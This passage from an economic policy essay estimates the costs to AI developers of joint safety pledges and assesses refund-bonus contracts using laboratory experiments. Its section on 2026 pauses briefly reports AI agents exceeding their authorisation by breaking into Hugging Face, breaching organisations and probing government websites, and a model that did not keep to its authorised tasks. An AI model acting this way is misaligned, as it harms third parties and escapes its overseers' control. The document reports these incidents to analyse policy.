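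A second measure is the cost of idle computers. Anthropic rents capacity from xAI's parent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which puts the bill at about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December. Leaving all of it unused would waste $0.7bn a week. If Anthropic used none of the computing capacity it must pay for in the year to September 2027, from any supplier, it would waste about $1.4bn a week.

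These figures are upper limits, because a firm can move chips from training to serving customers or testing safety. Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity. Its spending on short-term compute turned a $974m operating profit in the second quarter into a loss in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A pause in training would save money if it freed chips that could replace such purchases. The cost of a longer pledge depends largely on the contracts. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Anthropic owes $417bn or more whatever happens to its business. But either side could cancel an earlier, smaller version of the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

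Investors might instead count the return they would forgo. If they require 10 per cent a year, receiving every future profit a year late reduces a company's value by about 9 per cent, or $136bn for Anthropic and $114bn for OpenAI. Unlike weekly revenue, this measure reflects that most of the expected profit lies years ahead. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs analysts expect 2030 to be Anthropic's first year of positive free cash flow. However, a one-year limit on the rate of training would set a company back by less than a year. A three-month setback would cost Anthropic about $35bn and OpenAI about $29bn.

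A 1 per cent fall in valuation would be $15bn for Anthropic and $12.5bn for OpenAI, but there is no particular reason to expect a fall of 1 per cent rather than 0.1 or 10 per cent. A 1 per cent fall would also be almost impossible to detect. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares fell 13 per cent between the opening and the close, taking about $260bn off its value. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributes that fall to investors taking quick profits and to a falling market.

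A pledge could even raise a company's value. Alphabet's shares fell in July when it announced more spending on AI infrastructure, so its investors might welcome an agreement that let it spend less. Outside testing might also prevent a costly recall. After the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because it feared a similar order could cost it billions in revenue.

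The last measure is the market share that signers would lose to a firm outside the pledge, which corresponds to G rather than S. Five per cent of Anthropic's revenue is about $4bn a year, and a few customers' decisions could shift that much. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some customers switch quickly. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, the share of text handled by open models (which anyone can download and modify) rose from 13 per cent in April to more than half in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so counting text alone would exaggerate its loss.

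Other customers are slower to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that switching suppliers stays difficult for longer because customers build Claude's programming tools into their own systems. An outsider might therefore win few of these customers with a month's head start, but with a year's it might win many and would then be hard to replace.

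### Waiting together and waiting alone

A delay costs a developer less if its rivals delay too, because its customers then have less reason to switch to a rival with newer models. Suppose a joint pledge delays Anthropic's new models by a month. If half of the $10bn that its run rate gained in October depended on new models, and revenue lags by that amount for a year, Anthropic loses $5bn in revenue. If half of that would have been profit, the joint delay costs it $2.5bn. If Anthropic instead delays alone and a tenth of its revenue moves to competitors for a year, it loses another $8.1bn in revenue and about $4bn in profit, bringing the total lost profit to roughly $6.5bn.

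A joint delay may also reduce the pressure to cut prices. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20 per cent in September, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80 per cent in July. If slower releases made such cuts less frequent, the firms might recover some of the joint cost from their customers, and S could even fall below zero. That would help a sponsor but worry a competition authority.

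The saving from acting together shrinks as the delay grows. Epoch AI, a research institute cited by Hürriyet Daily News, finds that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. During a four-week delay, the five developers would keep most of their lead over open models, including those from Chinese companies outside the pledge. After four months, the open models might have caught up, and they cost much less to use. The joint cost of a pledge is therefore likely to rise faster than its length.

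The cost also depends on what else a company sells. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that this revenue varies with how much customers use the tools, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed. A drop in sales therefore quickly reduces profit. Google and Meta can rely on advertising revenue while their models are on hold. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, would also keep receiving money from it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must spend $111bn on Google's cloud regardless of how much it uses.

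Like Anthropic, OpenAI depends on its models, but it loses far more money. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter exceeded $0.8bn a week. A pacing pledge would reduce those losses if OpenAI's contracts let it spend less while it trained more slowly, but investors counting on rapid growth might then supply less capital.

SpaceX is a different case because it rents Anthropic the kind of computing capacity that a pacing pledge would make less useful. The pledge could slow progress on SpaceX's own models and also reduce Anthropic's payments to it, which will soon reach $37bn a year.

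A diversified company is cheaper to compensate but may have more reason to stay out. Google could refuse a four-of-five pledge, fund its own training from advertising and take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which get most of their revenue from their models. A sponsor that looked only at the joint cost would underestimate the bonus Google would require.

### What developers gave up in 2026

The pauses of 2026 show what two developers would accept without payment. In July, OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In August the company said it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks. The pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also delayed its largest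 planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, with some exemptions, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked the pause to agents that had tested the defences of US government websites. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI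 had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, thezvi wrote that he was already waiting for version 6.2, so OpenAI may have lost weeks of sales rather than a generation of products.

OpenAI also gave up its plan to go public in 2026. Berkowitz reports that Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Forgoing the listing may have been a real sacrifice, since Anthropic raised $107bn from its own listing and a private share sale alongside it. But OpenAI later cut its private fundraising target from at least $30bn to between $15bn and $20bn, which suggests a listing might have been difficult anyway.

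A company that pauses alone must expect some benefit, such as avoiding another incident or a government crackdown, that exceeds the cost of pausing alone. A joint pause of the same kind and length would normally cost it less, so a bonus slightly above the signing cost would be enough under a unanimous pledge. Altman publicly made a similar judgement when he said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that safety measures and monitoring "have significant costs" but that pacing would be well worth them.

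This evidence covers only short, limited pauses. They lasted weeks, followed failures of the firms' own models, and did not require the firms to withdraw the products that earned most of their revenue. OpenAI might accept two weeks without reinforcement learning after a break-in and still refuse to limit all its training for a year.

The financial results do not show how much the pauses cost. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the quarter that included the August pause and the start of the September one. Its reported valuation in November was 47 per cent higher than in March but below the $1.4tn it had sought, and Nairametrics attributes the smaller fundraising target to worries about infrastructure spending. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10bn in October, after its own pause, and in November it sold shares above the price range it had first set. Growth this fast would hide a loss of a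 few hundred million dollars, and nobody can know how much faster the firms would have grown without the pauses.

Anthropic's leaders have unusual freedom to accept such a loss. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The founders will control 50.1 per cent of ordinary votes, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Amodei promised on the day of the listing to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi concludes less generously from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators but will not otherwise pace itself unless the industry does. If that reading is right, an assurance contract would suit Anthropic.

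### A firm that expects to win

A more basic objection is that money cannot influence a firm that expects to win a decisive lead. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, the first developer to automate its research might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. Suppose a firm values that lead at $10tn and thinks a pacing pledge would reduce its chance of winning it by five percentage points. The pledge would then cost the firm $500bn in expectation, many times the largest estimate from the ordinary measures. A refund bonus could not offset that loss, because it is paid only if the pledge drive fails.

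How much the pledge reduces a firm's chance of winning depends on the terms. If every developer trains at half its previous speed, the leader stays ahead but takes longer to reach the prize. If all must stop at the same level of capability, as Pachocki suggested, the others can catch up while the leader waits. A limit on training speed should therefore hurt the leader's chances less than a cap on capability, though it still gives rivals more time to find a better method.

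A firm may also race because it fears losing rather than because it expects to win. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not automate its research. A joint pledge would ease that fear, since the rivals would have to slow down too. It would not help a firm that was confident of winning and did not mind the danger. Both motives can produce the same behaviour, and a firm that wanted a larger payment would have a reason to claim that it expected to win.

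Hürriyet Daily News notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and PitchBook's estimate of six to 12 months is consistent with that. This record suggests that a firm that feels certain of winning is overconfident. It does not refute the objection, because people who expect a decisive lead think self-improvement will break the pattern. If five firms each put their chance of winning at 40 per cent, they cannot all be right, but a sponsor still has to deal with what they believe.

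For OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, the pauses are hard to reconcile with a belief that any week might decide the contest. The shelved release is weaker evidence against that belief, because a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it for research. For the same reason, the objection hardly affects the release pledge. A firm pursuing a decisive lead could wait for outside tests before selling a model and lose only revenue. The pacing pledge, however, would limit the training its lead depended on.

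If Anthropic's owners thought that joint pacing would make a disaster that wiped out the company one percentage point less likely, that alone would be worth $15bn to them at the offer price. A three-point reduction would be worth $45bn, which is $10bn more than a $35bn joint cost. Whether the largest developers would sign a pacing pledge therefore depends more on how dangerous their leaders believe the race is than on any bonus a sponsor is likely to offer.

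### Cost ranges for the three pledges

The ranges in the table below are rough estimates for a one-year pledge. They assume that half of any lost revenue would have been profit and exclude the value of a decisive lead.

For the access pledge, a team of 20 to 50 evaluators at $1m each would cost between $0.02bn and $0.05bn a year, and would also take up employees' time. By thezvi's calculation, each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees supports over $6.6m of annual revenue, so 1 per cent of staff time corresponds to about $0.35bn. This overstates the loss, because revenue would not fall in proportion to the staff time used. The upper limit of $0.4bn covers both the evaluators and the staff time. The table lists at most half as much for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they had already promised access. A leak of trade secrets could cost any of the firms far more.

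The release pledge is assumed to delay each new model by a month. At the low end, half of a firm's growth depends on new models and the firm catches up after three months. At the high end, all of its growth depends on them and catching up takes a year. Anthropic's run rate grows by $10bn a month and OpenAI's by about $4.4bn, the average implied by its last two quarters. The ranges for the other firms are guesses scaled to OpenAI's. Google's cost is put at between a quarter of OpenAI's and all of it, and the cost for Meta and xAI at between zero and half.

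The pacing pledge would leave each developer three months behind by the end of the year. The low figures for Anthropic and OpenAI assume that half their growth depends on new models and that they close the gap over a second year. The high figures are three months of lost returns to investors. Google's range is the cost of leaving between a tenth and a half of $200bn of equipment idle for three months, assuming that depreciation and forgone returns amount to 30 per cent of the equipment's value a year. Meta's range is calculated the same way, using an assumed $150bn of equipment. Neither range includes growth lost in advertising or cloud services. xAI might lose nothing if its parent could rent out the idle chips, or about $9bn if Anthropic cancelled a quarter of its contract for a year.

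Signing would involve legal and management costs, and could also temporarily lower a developer's share price while the outcome was uncertain. The lower price would matter mainly to a company that was selling shares. If Anthropic's share price had been 1 per cent lower in November, it would have raised about $1bn less than the $105bn it raised for itself. OpenAI would run a similar risk if it signed shortly before a listing in 2027.

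The outsider's gain is calculated from the $121bn a year that Anthropic and OpenAI take in together. An outsider such as Google is assumed to win 2 to 10 per cent of that revenue for a year under the release pledge, and 10 to 30 per cent under the pacing pledge.

| Cost or gain ($bn) | Access pledge | Release pledge | Pacing pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cost to Anthropic | 0–0.2 | 0.6–5 | 7.5–35 |
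| Joint cost to OpenAI | 0–0.2 | 0.3–2 | 3–29 |
| Joint cost to Google | 0.02–0.4 | 0.1–2 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Joint cost to Meta | 0.02–0.4 | 0–1 | 1–5.5 |
| Joint cost to xAI | 0.02–0.4 | 0–1 | 0–9 |
| Signing cost for each firm | 0.01–0.1 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.1–1 |
| Outsider's gain | About 0 | 1–6 | 6–18 |

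## What experiments show about bonus size

In theory, a firm that would gain from a unanimous pledge needs a bonus only slightly above its signing cost, and a larger bonus has no further effect. Laboratory experiments suggest that size matters more than the theory predicts. Groups of students succeeded in funding a shared project more often when the bonus was 20% of each contribution than when it was 10%, and the 10% bonus worked only slightly better than none. But the students could choose how much to give, and a group could succeed even if some members gave nothing, while a unanimous pledge requires every firm to sign.

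### Bonuses in group fundraising

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first experiment on refund bonuses. Each person's bonus was proportional to their contribution, and the experiment tested how bonus size, group size and the information available to members affected the outcome. People responded as the theory predicts, apart from systematic errors that fit a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people don't always choose their best option but make a mistake less often the more it would cost them. A larger bonus can therefore help even where a smaller one should be enough, because it makes refusing to contribute a more costly mistake.

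In their 2019 experiment, Cason and Zubrickas let people contribute over time and varied the number of projects they could support. Bonuses substantially raised the success rate when there were several projects, and the gains outweighed the cost of the bonuses.

Cason and colleagues developed this design further in 2021, using data from 280 students at Purdue University. Each group of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each member's value for the project was a random number between 20 and 100, known only to that member. Members could add to their contributions at any time but not withdraw them, and everyone could see the running total. If the group reached 300, all ten received their values, whether or not they had contributed. If it fell short, contributors got their money back plus any bonus.

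The table gives results for eight rules, in experimental dollars. The fundraiser's return is calculated from an assumed production cost of 273. The fundraiser therefore keeps at least 27 if the fundraising succeeds, but has to pay the bonuses if it fails.

| Bonus rule | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall of failed campaigns | Average bonuses per campaign | Fundraiser's average return |
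|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 43.5% | 86.2 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 10% of pledges made in the first minute | 49% | 58.0 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29.0 | 21.4 | 3.1 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 49.8 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 to anyone who gives at least 30 | 50% | 34.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 6 to anyone who gives at least 30 | 63% | 36.6 | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| 6 to the first five who give at least 30 | 48% | 41.2 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
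| 6 to the first five who give at least 50 | 56% | 35.7 | 9.5 | 17.4 |

A bonus of 10 per cent of early pledges raised the success rate by about five percentage points, and a bonus of 20 per cent raised it by more than 23. The fixed bonuses of 3 and 6 were roughly 10 and 20 per cent of a typical contribution, since each member's equal share of the target was 30. They raised the success rate by about six and 20 points respectively. The increases from both 20 per cent bonuses were unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The smaller bonuses are harder to judge because only four groups tried each of them.

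Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin. Members who saw little money come in were less likely to contribute later, and in failed campaigns more than a fifth of members gave nothing. With a 20 per cent bonus on all pledges, that share fell to 8 per cent. Nearly 94 per cent of these campaigns reached a point where one member could have profited by paying the entire remaining amount, compared with 65 per cent of those without a bonus. But half of the campaigns that reached this point took 110 seconds or more to do so. Members were waiting for one another, and some groups ran out of time before meeting a target they could have reached.

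Restricting the bonus to the first minute cut the median time to reach that point to 58 seconds. Contributions continued after the bonus expired, which suggests people were responding to the cooperation they had already seen. If a safety pledge had a long signing period, an early bonus deadline might likewise keep five companies from all waiting until the last day.

There is only weak evidence for Cason and colleagues' conclusion that bonuses can pay for themselves. With the 20 per cent early bonus, the fundraiser earned an average of 16.4 per campaign, 1 more than with no bonus, and that difference is smaller than the standard error of either average. The 20 per cent bonus on all pledges cost the fundraiser most of its return. The results look better for the group as a whole. Its average gain, measured as project value minus contributions and any bonuses paid, was 140 without a bonus, 158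 with the bonus on all pledges and 190 with the early bonus.

The sponsor of a safety pledge collects nothing from the signers, so the more useful figure is what it pays for each additional success. Dividing the average bonuses by the increase in the success rate gives about 55 for the 20 per cent early bonus, 127 for the bonus on all pledges and 164 for the 10 per cent early bonus. The true figure for the 10 per cent bonus could be very different, because its effect on the success rate is so uncertain. Halving the early bonus may therefore save the sponsor less than it appears to.

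None of the eight rules offered a bonus that was too large, so these results can't show at what size a bonus would start to make failure attractive. A failed campaign had raised less than 300, so a 20 per cent bonus would always cost less than 60, while the group always stood to gain at least 169 from success.

### Offering a bonus as a sign of confidence

A bonus may also work by signaling that the sponsor expects the project to attract enough support. Promising a bonus costs such a sponsor little, whereas a sponsor who expects the project to fail would probably have to pay it. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) compares this to a warranty, which costs less to offer on a reliable product.

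Cason and colleagues tested the idea with 168 Purdue students, who met in groups of two inventors and two investors. An invention needed $1 from each investor. If both invested, a good invention earned each of them $3 and a bad one lost them their dollar. An investor who kept the dollar earned a safe $1.50. Inventors knew whether their invention was good, but investors only sometimes received a warning about a bad one. An inventor who offered a bonus had to pay $1 if only one investor took part.

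In some sessions the inventors decided whether to offer a bonus, and in the others a computer assigned bonuses at random. Good inventions attracted both investors 46 per cent of the time when inventors decided and 17.5 per cent when the computer did. Bad inventions attracted both about 13 per cent of the time in either kind of session. Inventors offered bonuses on 70 per cent of good inventions and 31 per cent of bad ones, so about 63 per cent of the inventions they offered with a bonus were good, compared with 43 per cent of all inventions.

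The bonus money seems to have influenced investors more than what the bonus signalled about quality. Investors who had received no warning invested about 24 per cent of the time when there was no bonus. A random bonus, which conveyed no information about quality, raised this to 59 per cent, and a bonus the inventor had chosen to offer raised it to 79 per cent. At those odds, investors offered the random bonus should have declined to invest, because keeping their dollar had a higher expected return.

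Bonuses also drew people into bad investments. When inventors made the decision, bad inventions succeeded 31 per cent of the time with a bonus and 4 per cent without one. A developer's lawyers and accountants would presumably be more careful than the students, but a sponsor still should not treat a signature won with a large bonus as evidence that the firm expects to gain from the pledge.

The signal would be most useful to a sponsor who had spoken privately to all five developers and learned that each was willing to sign. The sponsor could then offer a large bonus at little risk, and each firm could infer from the offer that the others were willing. The firms would learn much less about V − S, because each knows its own costs better than the sponsor does.

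These results also show how hard it is to get everyone to take part. When each of two investors takes part 79 per cent of the time, both take part about 62 per cent of the time. If five firms each signed independently at that rate, all five would sign only 31 per cent of the time.

### Owners who hold out

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas also tested bonuses on the holdout problem in *Breaking Ground* (*Journal of Urban Economics*, 2026). In this problem, a sale needs several owners, such as those of adjoining plots, to accept, but owners who refuse can earn more. Of the experiments, this one is closest to the AI developers' situation, because each owner controls something that may be essential to the project.

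According to the abstract reproduced on Marginal Revolution, participants played the owners and decided in each round whether to accept an offer to sell. By the second half of the sessions, owners with a bonus made 35 per cent more sales than owners without one and reached the threshold nearly twice as often. Efficiency also improved.

Owners with a bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often, so owners without one must have missed it in roughly half of their rounds or more. The threshold explains why successes rose more than sales. In the earlier example of a four-of-five pledge, raising each firm's chance of signing by one third, from 60 to 80 per cent, more than doubled the chance of success, but it took a bonus ten times as large. The experiment supports the prediction that a bonus helps when people can profit by staying out. It does not show that a bonus large enough to persuade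 developers would be affordable, because that depends on how much a firm can earn by refusing.

The participants also had practice that developers would not get. The gains of 35 per cent and nearly double come from the second half of the sessions, after the owners had experienced both failed and completed sales. Practice does not always help, though. In the 2021 fundraising experiment, the success rate fell by about one percentage point per round as students increasingly waited until the final seconds to contribute.

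*Who's Holding Out?*, Winn and McCarter's experimental study of land assembly without refund bonuses, found that much of the lost value came from buyers who offered too little, rather than from sellers who held out strategically. A developer that refuses a safety pledge may similarly be objecting to poor terms. If so, the sponsor could do more by reducing the joint cost than by raising the bonus.

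Winn and McCarter also let the buyer choose a less valuable plot elsewhere, which reduced delays by 35.7 per cent and almost eliminated failed purchases. A sponsor could do something similar by accepting any four of the five developers, but the incentives would differ because a developer outside the pledge can gain customers, whereas a landowner whom the buyer replaces loses a sale.

*Land-Assembly and Externalities* examines a case closer to that of the outsider. Its laboratory experiments concern developments that raise the price of neighbouring properties whose owners did not sell, which it treats as an obstacle as important as a seller who demands too much. However, a neighbour can gain without the seller losing, whereas an outside AI developer would gain partly at the expense of those taking part.

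### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Field evidence is better for ordinary refunds than for refund bonuses. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to support a university fundraising campaign. Some requests promised to return the money if the campaign missed its target, and some announced that the campaign already had a larger amount of seed money. Both changes increased donations, as theory had predicted. For an AI pledge, a public commitment from one or two developers before the others decide might serve as seed money.

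Refunds may matter less when a contribution is useful even if the group misses its target. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, gave groups some benefit from every contribution and a further benefit if they reached a threshold. Almost all groups reached it, and refunds made only a small difference. The access pledge partly fits this pattern, because outside evaluators can find problems at one company even if another refuses to admit them. That may be why Anthropic and OpenAI could promise access without waiting for their rivals.

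In *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, Li, Liu and Swallow used laboratory and field experiments to study contracts for environmental benefits. Protecting an ecosystem, like building a dike, benefits people whether or not they pay for it. The field experiments come closer to real public goods, but they involve little competition, since a resident who declines to pay for a habitat does not take business from a neighbour who does.

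The documented online trial offered a book review and ended one contributor short, with $45 at stake. No field experiment appears to have offered a refund bonus to competing companies.

### From students to AI developers

Participants in the 2021 fundraising experiment earned an average of $26.25 each, including a fixed payment of $5. Fifty experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so a 20 per cent bonus on a contribution of 30 experimental dollars was worth 12 US cents. This was enough to change the students' behaviour because their other costs and gains were also small, and clicking a button took almost no effort.

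It isn't obvious how to convert that 20 per cent into a bonus for a developer. A typical member in the experiment valued the project at 60 and paid 30 towards it, so a bonus of 6 was a fifth of both the member's cost and gain. For a developer with a V of $12bn and an S of $10bn, a fifth of the joint cost is $2bn, but a fifth of the gain is $0.4bn, which would not cover the $0.5bn signing cost. If developers behaved like the students, the sponsor should probably offer more than the theoretical minimum of just over $0.5bn, but the experiments don't show how much more.

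Each student also knew exactly what success would be worth, while a developer considering a pacing pledge would be far less certain. The estimated joint cost of that pledge to Anthropic is $7.5bn to $35bn, and a bonus of $0.6bn looks trivial by comparison. The estimated joint cost of the access pledge is at most $0.4bn for any of the firms, so a bonus of similar size could influence the decision. The fundraising results are therefore a better guide to the access pledge than to the pacing pledge.

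Every project in the 2021 study was worth more than its target. Cason and colleagues chose this condition to isolate the coordination problem, and suggest relaxing it in future work. For the pacing pledge, the main uncertainty is whether success would leave every signer better off. The signalling experiment included projects that lost money, and the bonuses attracted investors to those as well as to good ones.

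A single refusal would also defeat a unanimous pledge, whereas contributors to a fundraising campaign can make up for members who give nothing. Even in successful campaigns with the 20 per cent early bonus, about 5 per cent of members gave nothing. If each of five firms refused that often, independently of the rest, a unanimous pledge would fail more than a fifth of the time. Firms might refuse less often than the students did, because nobody can gain by free riding on a unanimous pledge. But company leaders answer to boards and shareholders who may disagree about the decision, while each student decided alone.

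The research also comes from a small group. Tabarrok and Zubrickas developed the theory, and one or both of them worked with Cason on each of the main laboratory studies. Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution that the bonuses "work!", which is fair for the problems those studies tested. Replications by other researchers would make the finding more secure, especially if those researchers had no stake in the mechanism.

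### A closer test

An experiment on safety pledges could use groups of five players, each representing a company. If $1 in the laboratory stood for $1bn, success could be worth $12 to each player, complying could cost $10 and signing 50 cents. Under a unanimity rule, different groups would receive no refund bonus or one of 60 cents, $2 or $3.

The theory predicts that a bonus of 60 cents will work about as well as one of $2. If it worked much less well, sponsors would need a margin above the signing cost. Players should also be able to talk and make side payments, as companies might. A $3 bonus exceeds the earlier $2.50 limit for side deals, so players could profit by paying one player to refuse. A lower success rate at $3 than at $2 would suggest that the limit matters in practice.

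Further groups could test the harder cases. In some groups, four signatures would be enough, and the player who stayed out would take money from the others. In other groups, one player would secretly lose $5 if the pledge took effect. That player should refuse to sign, whatever the bonus, once the others seem certain to sign, but the investors who accepted random bonuses suggest that some people would sign anyway.

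A developer would probably consider such an offer only once, so each group should play only once, which requires more people. An experimenter would need about 42 groups at each bonus level, or 840 people across all four levels, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in success from 40 to 70 per cent. Paying them at the average earnings of 2021 would cost about $22,000. Company lawyers and executives would be better participants than students, but they would expect to be paid more.

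Experimenters could use language models as simulated players to find confusing instructions or loopholes in the rules before recruiting people. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) repeats the signalling experiment with language models in place of students, to see whether the models' choices match the students'. But even a model that imitated students perfectly would not show how a company's board would decide.

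A trial with real companies could begin with a small commitment, such as admitting a shared team of evaluators for one month. The sponsor would offer a bonus to some groups of smaller AI companies but not to others, and compare how many groups agreed unanimously. These companies also have boards, investors and competitors, but each would risk far less than a frontier developer that agreed to slow its training for a year.

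## How a bonus pool is secured, priced and gamed

A developer that signs a pledge because of its refund bonus has to trust the sponsor to pay if another firm refuses. The sponsor therefore needs enough money for the worst case, even if it expects to pay nothing. A pledge fails only when fewer than K firms sign, so at most K − 1 firms can claim the bonus, and the pool must hold (K − 1)F.

| | All five must sign | Four of five must sign |
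|---|---|---|
| Bonus per signer (F) | $1bn | $45.5bn |
| Most signers that can claim it | 4 | 3 |
| Bonus pool | $4bn | $136.5bn |
| Assumed chance of failure | 30% | 20% |
| Signers left after a failure | 3 on average | 3, the most possible |
| Average cost to the sponsor | $0.9bn | $27.3bn |

The $45.5bn comes from the earlier example of an uncertain firm that could take $5bn of extra profit from its rivals by staying out. That firm put the chance of failure at one in five if it signed.

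The sponsor's average cost depends on how often the pledge fails and how many firms have signed when it does. If the five firms decided independently and all five signed 70 per cent of the time, most failures would be caused by a single refusal. A failure would leave 3.9 signers on average, each owed $1bn. Because the pledge would fail only 30 per cent of the time, the sponsor's average cost would be about $1.16bn. If something drove several firms away at once, such as a change in government policy, the sponsor would owe fewer bonuses.

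A sponsor could shrink the larger pool by offering $45.5bn only to the most reluctant firm. If $0.6bn each was enough for the others, the pool would fall to $46.7bn. But every firm would then have a reason to act reluctant to get the larger offer.

A sponsor could split a fixed budget among the signers, as in the crowdfunding model of Damle and colleagues. This would cap the bill but would not save money on a unanimous pledge. Paying four signers $1bn each would still require $4bn, and the sponsor would owe the full amount even if only one firm signed. The average cost would rise to $1.2bn, and each signer would gain when its rivals refused to sign.

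While the sponsor waits for signatures, it loses only the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. If the pool earned five percentage points a year less than the sponsor's other investments, a six-month wait would cost about $0.1bn for the $4bn pool and $3.4bn for the $136.5bn pool.

### A sponsor without revenue

Tabarrok's sponsor can make a profit. If X people sign and the contract fails, the sponsor loses XF. If it succeeds, the sponsor earns XS − C, where C is the cost of providing the good. By requiring everyone to sign and setting S just below V, the sponsor could keep almost all the surplus, although Tabarrok expects competition between sponsors to push S down towards C/N. The sponsor of a safety pledge also loses XF if the pledge fails, but earns nothing if it succeeds, because S is revenue the developers forgo rather than a fee they pay.

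In the fundraising experiment by Cason and colleagues, the early bonus raised the fundraiser's average return from 25.4 to 31.8 experimental dollars when a project cost 250 to produce and the target was 300. Without income from successful campaigns, the fundraiser would have lost an average of 12.8 by offering the bonus and nothing by not offering it.

The bonus's value to the sponsor depends on how much it improves the odds of success. If an average cost of $0.9bn raised the chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent, each additional success would cost the sponsor $3bn. If it raised the chance only from 65 to 70 per cent, each would cost $18bn. A participant in the Foresight Institute discussion doubted that the bonus improves on an ordinary unanimous contract, since it makes success only slightly more likely and can be expensive when the contract fails. The objection is good if the firms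 already trust one another to sign, but weaker if each is waiting for the rest.

A sponsor could restore some of the missing revenue by charging the developers a fee when the pledge takes effect. With a 70 per cent chance of success, a fee of about $0.26bn from each of five signers would cover the average cost of the bonuses. A firm that gained $2bn from the pledge could afford this. But the fee would add to the joint cost and might deter a firm that expected to gain very little. The sponsor would still need to find the $4bn before anyone signed.

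### Who holds the money and the risk

The simplest way to secure a bonus is escrow, in which an independent agent holds the money and releases it either to the signers or back to the sponsor. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay when it receives specified documents, then recovers the money from the sponsor. The sponsor does not have to sell its investments in advance, but it needs enough wealth to satisfy the bank. At an assumed annual fee of 1 per cent, a $4bn letter of credit would cost $40m a year.

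Under either arrangement, the sponsor still bears the loss if the pledge fails. The sponsor could transfer that risk to an insurer in exchange for a premium, or to investors through a catastrophe bond, which insurers normally use for natural disasters. Investors in such a bond hand over their money at the start and receive interest. If the disaster happens, the issuer uses their money to pay for the damage; otherwise, they get it back. A bond for a bonus pool would pay the signers if the pledge failed.

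| Arrangement | Who bears the loss if the pledge fails | What the sponsor pays if the pledge succeeds | What a developer might worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The sponsor | Forgone investment returns and the agent's fee | Grounds on which the agent could withhold the money |
| Letter of credit | The sponsor, or the bank if the sponsor cannot repay it | The bank's fee | Whether it can obtain the right documents |
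| Insurance | The insurer | The premium | Exclusions and disputed claims |
| Catastrophe bond | The investors | The premium on top of ordinary interest | Whether the bond's terms match the pledge's |

A refund bonus costs almost nothing if everyone signs, but insurance and catastrophe bonds remove this advantage, which is one of its main attractions. For the unanimous pledge, the average loss of $0.9bn is 22.5 per cent of the $4bn pool. If investors wanted another five percentage points for taking the risk, the sponsor would pay them $1.1bn whether or not the pledge succeeded. A sponsor that could spare $4bn would save money on average by keeping the risk, but one that had only $1.1bn might have no other way to make the offer.

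The catastrophe-bond market could fund the smaller pool. According to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026), investors held just under $65bn of these bonds in the middle of 2026, and the record for new bonds in a year was about $25bn. A $4bn bond would be 6 per cent of the market, and a $136.5bn bond would be more than twice its size.

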